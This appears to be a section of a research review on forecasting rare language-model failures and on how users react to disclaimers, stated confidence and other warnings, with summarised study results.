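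Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method mostly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The same approach could apply to wrong answers on easy tasks, but they didn't test that. It would forecast how bad the worst request will be, but not which request it is.

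*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses similar estimates for individual requests to forecast the chance that at least one of n new requests is riskier than a given level.

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that this isn't enough for an accurate forecast. It splits the forecast's error into several parts. One comes from fitting a line to only the top few scores, which usually makes the forecast too high, the safer mistake. Another comes from any bend in the true curve. A third makes the forecast too low when the test happens to miss a rare group of high-risk tasks that the deployment includes.

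In one of their experiments, a program has to find its way across a grid. Most grids have no traps, but about 0.15% are full of them. A test of 100 grids has an 86% chance of including no trapped grids, while a deployment of 2,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one and includes three on average. A line fitted to scores from a test without trapped grids can't predict the danger, because those scores contain no information about it.

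Another experiment used a language model that had to keep a password secret. In one example, the line predicted a probability of about 35% that the riskiest prompt would reveal the password. The true probability was about 93%, because a few prompts in the deployment set came from a more effective kind of attack.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that its failures follow a line that the test can reveal. At first, this often made models more predictable by making them worse, so the researchers blocked any change that would raise a task's risk. In the grid experiment, the squared error of the worst-case forecast then fell to a fourteenth of its original value, and the program's worst performance also improved. But the models were tiny. The training data also included examples of the dangerous group, so the method offers little protection against a rare domain that nobody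 has thought of.

A developer who suspects that a model fails in a particular domain can test it there directly. If the model gets half the questions in that domain wrong, it will answer ten out of ten correctly only about once in a thousand tests. If the domain makes up 0.15% of requests, a random sample would need almost 6,700 requests, on average, to include ten from it.

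## What users do with warnings

An accurate warning helps only if the user acts on it. Users also have their own expectations about where a model will succeed, and they often form them the way they would for a person.

### What people infer from one correct answer

Anyone who can solve multivariable calculus problems can also add, so once we've seen a person do calculus, we don't need to test their addition. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people apply this reasoning to language models.

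In one survey, respondents estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to change them. Revisions were fairly predictable. BERT, a small language model trained on the earlier responses, used the text of a pair to predict whether most people would revise their estimate, and achieved an AUROC of 0.81. Predictions based only on whether the model being judged had answered the other question correctly achieved 0.60. BERT's predictions also suggest that people revise more often after seeing a failure, with an average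 predicted chance of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

People drew wrong inferences about Llama-2-70B in several cases. After seeing it solve an economics problem about consumer spending, they became more confident that it could evaluate a simple arithmetic expression, which it got wrong. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but failed to identify which of two acts was clearly immoral, a stabbing or taking away a child's games.

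Because of such inferences, users can get worse results from a more capable model. Suppose model A can only do arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give A only arithmetic, which it always gets right. After seeing B solve a multivariable problem, they give it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, and it fails on a third of them.

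Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to simulate people's beliefs. They scored each model by how well those beliefs matched its results, with a penalty for misplaced trust. When users required only a 50% chance of success, GPT-4 scored highest. When they required 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, compared with 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca.

That difference is tiny, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% setting, the score is almost entirely the average chance of failure that simulated users assigned to questions the model got wrong. On average, they therefore gave the model a little over a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, whichever model they were judging. There is better evidence that these users misplaced their trust in every model than that stronger models mislead people more.

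No one seems to have repeated the survey with newer models, and people's expectations may have changed after several years of using them. But experience may not remove the habit. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of survey participants, warns that researchers can make the same mistake when a model's answers resemble people's.

### Teaching people where a model fails

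One remedy is to teach users about a model's weak spots before they rely on it. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, describe a pipeline with four stages:

1. Choose a model and a set of questions, and sort the questions by whether the model answered them correctly.
2. Have a program find groups of questions that the model often fails, and describe each group in words.
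3. Turn the descriptions into guidelines, such as not using the model for linear equations in one variable, and teach them to users with practice questions.
4. Test whether the teaching helped.

Hussein Mozannar and colleagues ran the whole pipeline in 2023. Afterwards, people classified images more accurately with help from an image-recognition model, but they did no better on exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. Stringham and colleagues examined three possible reasons for the lack of improvement on exam questions. The model's errors might not form groups worth teaching, the program might describe the groups badly, or the final test might measure the wrong thing.

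To see whether suitable groups exist, they used labels people had already given the questions, such as the school subject. They counted a group as worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. On mathematics exam questions, all five subjects qualified for GPT-3.5. On health questions, two subjects qualified, and they contained 36.7% of its errors. On 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, five skills qualified, and they contained 37.6% of its errors.

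Groups worth teaching exist, but GPT-4o had only one on the school problems, and it contained 11.2% of the model's errors there. Even a user who learned that group's guideline perfectly would have no guideline for the other 88.8%. A lower threshold would bring in more groups, but users would have to remember more guidelines and would avoid more correct answers.

The researchers then tested four automatic methods of describing the groups. A language model rated how closely each method's descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Mozannar and colleagues' method, which clusters similar questions, never averaged above 3.25. Giving GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking what they had in common often did better, with averages from 2.9 to 4.5.

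A rating of 3 usually meant that a description left out something important. For example, one poor description of problems about multiplying or dividing fractions emphasized adding and subtracting instead, so a user who learned it would avoid the wrong problems. The ratings also don't drop when a method adds descriptions of groups that the model handles well, so they may make all four methods look better than they are.

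To test the last explanation, Stringham and colleagues ran a new study that asked people whether they would use the model for each question, would not use it, or were uncertain. The earlier study had measured how accurately people answered questions with the model's help, but someone can correctly recognize that a model is likely to fail and still not know the answer.

The 20 participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, recruited after an online pilot in which only two of six people clearly understood the task. Each participant judged 20 questions, learned Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, and judged the same 20 questions again. Eighteen improved. The effect was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009).

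The average hides large differences between subjects:

| Subject | Correct before teaching | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Questions that fit none of the descriptions | 0% | 63% |

The lesson described sociology questions as a strength, and participants seem to have applied this to moral scenarios. They also seem to have applied a warning about calculations to machine learning. A guideline can therefore create new mistakes on questions it doesn't clearly cover. Questions from a rare domain are likely to be among these, because the people who wrote the guidelines had no examples of them.

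The questions in the last row, which fit no description, may account for most of the overall improvement. The right response to them was "uncertain", which participants never gave before the lesson. If five of each person's 20 questions were of this kind, as the study's description suggests, the rise from 0% to 63% on those questions would add about 16 percentage points to the average score. The reported gain was 11 points for participants with graduate training in computer science and 20 points for the rest. Many participants may therefore have learned mainly when to answer "uncertain".

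The study also had no control group that judged the questions twice without a lesson. It shows that people can learn and apply rules about a model's failures, but it didn't test whether they got better results with the model afterwards.

### How wording changes what people believe

An assistant can express doubt in the answer itself, so users don't have to learn guidelines in advance. Without such cues, people are poor at telling which answers to trust. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities.

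The models therefore had useful information that their wording didn't convey. In a second experiment, the researchers had each model begin its explanation by saying that it was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. People's confidence in the answers rose and fell with the model's stated confidence. Longer explanations also made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

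Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's token probabilities. With these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. In both experiments, people mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. They chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

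The exact phrase can matter a great deal. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings:

| Opening of the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

All the percentages are multiples of 4, so each may come from only about 25 responses, and small differences between phrases mean little. But "pretty sure" clearly expresses much more doubt than "sure", which a developer might not expect.

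The effect is much smaller when people also see a full answer and can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web. Some worked without AI, and the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two groups, a random half of the answers began with an expression of doubt, in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and in a general form for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

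| | No AI | AI without doubt | First-person doubt | General doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

When the model expressed doubt in the first person, users' agreement with its answers fell by 6 percentage points and their accuracy rose by 9. Doubt phrased in general terms had weaker effects, which could be due to chance. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

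The doubt was random, so it gave no information about which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on answers without doubt (73.6%) as on answers with it (75.7%), so the wording seems to have made them more careful in general. Such caution is useful when half the answers are wrong, but it would be much less useful with an assistant that is right 97% of the time.

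A percentage had less effect in a similar experiment. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, again half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty, while the others saw it for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning, or for each word:

| | None | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
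| Agreed with the AI's answer | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in their own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

None of the uncertainty displays improved accuracy. The single percentage made people less sure of themselves but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the model. Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement. When the display showed uncertainty for each step, people opened links to check on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display. More detail about a model's uncertainty should encourage people to check its answers, but they can rely on that detail instead.

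The model itself generated the percentages for the whole answer, and Michael and colleagues found that such figures are often too high. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would respond to accurate percentages.

An assistant could turn an accurate percentage into words, but language models do this unreliably. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions and had them describe each with one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same prediction, but their choices didn't reliably follow the order of the probabilities. Giving them the exact probability didn't solve this problem, but a fixed table that assigns a phrase to each range of probabilities would.

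### Four warnings for one request

Suppose a user who doesn't know Befunge-98 asks for a short program in it. Models often respond to rare topics with fluent errors instead of doubt, as Badhe and colleagues point out, so the reply may look as competent as one in Python. Under the conditions of EsoLang-Bench, GPT-5.4 solved at most 11.2% of problems in this language. The assistant could warn the user in several ways:

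| Form | What the user might see | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes", below every reply | Tested, with mixed results |
| Percentage | "This program has about a 10% chance of working" | Tested on medical questions |
| Reason | "I have seen little of this language" | A proposal; researchers have tested related forms |
| Offer | "I can run this program and correct it if it fails" | A proposal; researchers have tested the tools, and sources as an aid to checking |

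The standing disclaimer is the same for Python and Befunge-98, so it can't help users tell a risky request from a safe one. It might still make people more careful in general. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people, varying whether short paragraphs of advice had a disclaimer and where it appeared. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. Some took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. But even when there was no disclaimer, people rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, so the ratings are a poor measure of its real effect.

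A percentage in a warning distinguishes between requests, and the user can weigh it against the effort of checking the answer. For Befunge-98, a developer could base the percentage on tests, but nobody has run tests for most rare languages. The model could estimate it instead, but no one has shown that its confidence falls enough in such a language. The percentage would also have to change with the tools available, because GPT-5.4 solved every Befunge-98 problem when it had a workspace where it could run its programs.

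A warning that gives a reason, rather than only a percentage, helps users judge which other tasks the model may fail. A user who reads that the language is the problem can expect trouble with the next Befunge-98 program and has no cause to distrust the assistant's Python. This could correct the mistaken inferences that Vafa and colleagues measured. The closest tests are Stringham and colleagues' lessons and an experiment, listed in the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), that gave people general descriptions of an AI's failure patterns and measured whether they caught its errors.

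The reason a warning gives also has to be true. A model has no record of how often a language appeared in its training data, so "I have seen little of this language" may sound plausible but have no evidence behind it. An assistant could base the claim on a corpus count, but counts barely predicted which of the esoteric languages models did better in. It would be safer to report a test result, such as "I usually fail at programs in this language unless I can run them".

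Even a true reason for a warning could make users rely more on a wrong answer if it becomes a long explanation. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. The finding about sources supports offering to look something up, although including links in an answer is not quite the same as offering to search.

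For the Befunge-98 program, the offer to run it is the most useful of the four, because the user only has to know what the program should do, not understand the code. The user can provide a sample input and the correct output. If the program is safe to run and takes little compute, the assistant may as well run it without asking. It then needs to warn the user only if the program still fails or if it has no interpreter. No one has tested how people respond to such an offer, and some might decline it because the first version looks finished.

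### Habituation, lost trust and users who can't check

People may stop noticing warnings they see all the time. Todkar suggests this explains why disclaimers at the top of AI-generated text had only a weak effect, but each person in the survey rated only about ten paragraphs. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Villavicencio and colleagues took only 20 to 25 minutes each, so none of these studies could measure what happens after months of use.

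Warning only when the forecast risk is high makes warnings rarer, but in a common domain most of them can still be false alarms, and users may learn to ignore these warnings too. Warnings that name a particular language or task may hold users' attention for longer, since a user would see them only when making that kind of request. This is a guess that needs testing over a longer period.

Warnings can also reduce trust in correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, doubt expressed in the first person made people want to use the system less, and one participant called it "very non-committal". A developer might therefore prefer doubt expressed in general terms, which didn't have this effect but did less to improve accuracy.

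However, that experiment attached doubt to answers at random, so the doubt couldn't help users identify wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that people trust correct answers more when the wording matches the model's confidence. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of a music recommender in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most. Warnings may therefore reduce trust less when the forecasts are accurate, but forecasts are often inaccurate in rare domains.

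The hardest case is a user who believes the warning but can't act on it. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study got better at recognizing doubtful answers but still couldn't find the right ones. Stringham and colleagues call this an open problem for their guidelines too.

Being able to check answers seems to help users, but it isn't sufficient. Accuracy rose among Kim and colleagues' participants, who could search the web, but not among Villavicencio and colleagues' participants, who could also search. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had only the web were at least as accurate as those who saw first-person doubt, and they took about half a minute less per question. When an assistant is wrong half the time, as it may be in a rare domain, sending the user to a better source can be more useful than giving an answer with a warning.
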